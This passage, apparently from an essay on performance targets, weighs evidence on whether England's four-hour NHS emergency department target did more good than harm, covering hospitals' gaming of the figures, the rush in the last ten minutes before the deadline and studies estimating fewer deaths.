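They also found a lot of gaming. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured waiting times. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients were seen within the target time, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been. One hospital met a separate target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

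Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because there was no systematic audit of the data. They proposed regular audits, more face-to-face inspection and some randomness in how officials assess performance. These changes would make gaming harder, but inspections cost money and hospitals may resent rules they can't predict.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested the four-hour target with data from all 155 English hospital trusts. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. This suggests that cases like those Bevan and Hood collected were not common or serious enough to cancel out the improvement across the country, though it doesn't refute the individual cases. The eye patients were harmed under a different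 target, so their case provides little evidence about the effects of the four-hour target.

Staff were certainly working to the deadline. The King's Fund, a health charity, cites a 2009 analysis in which 66 per cent of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21 per cent of all emergency patients. Some hospitals may have recorded false times or moved patients just to meet the deadline, but the same pattern would appear if doctors hurried to treat people who would otherwise have waited longer.

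In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated the target's effects by comparing this pile-up with the pattern they would expect without a deadline. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which raised costs, but mortality fell by 14 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, based on an earlier version of the research, gives a smaller effect, with deaths within a year falling from 9 to 8.7 per cent of affected patients. Even that implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life broadly in line with what the health service normally accepts.

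The deaths could have fallen because patients waited less or because hospitals admitted more of them. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a later study of more than 5 million patients that supports the first explanation. The study found about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. It was observational, so crowded hospitals may have had other problems that contributed to the deaths.

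In 2009 the *British Medical Journal* published two opposing articles titled *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* Bevan (2009), who had documented the gaming, argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. Gubb (2009) replied that the health service's worst problems, such as poor teamwork and communication, were cultural and that targets had aggravated them. Both could be right, because the mortality estimates cover one target and do not measure its effect on how staff work together.

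The four-hour target probably did more good than harm because the main way to meet it was to treat or admit patients sooner, and long waits are dangerous. The invoicing company's pop-up, by contrast, raised openings without getting anybody paid sooner. When NHS England planned to abolish the four-hour target, Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued for keeping it. Abolishing it would have ended the rush in the last ten minutes, but it could also have left more patients waiting six or eight hours.
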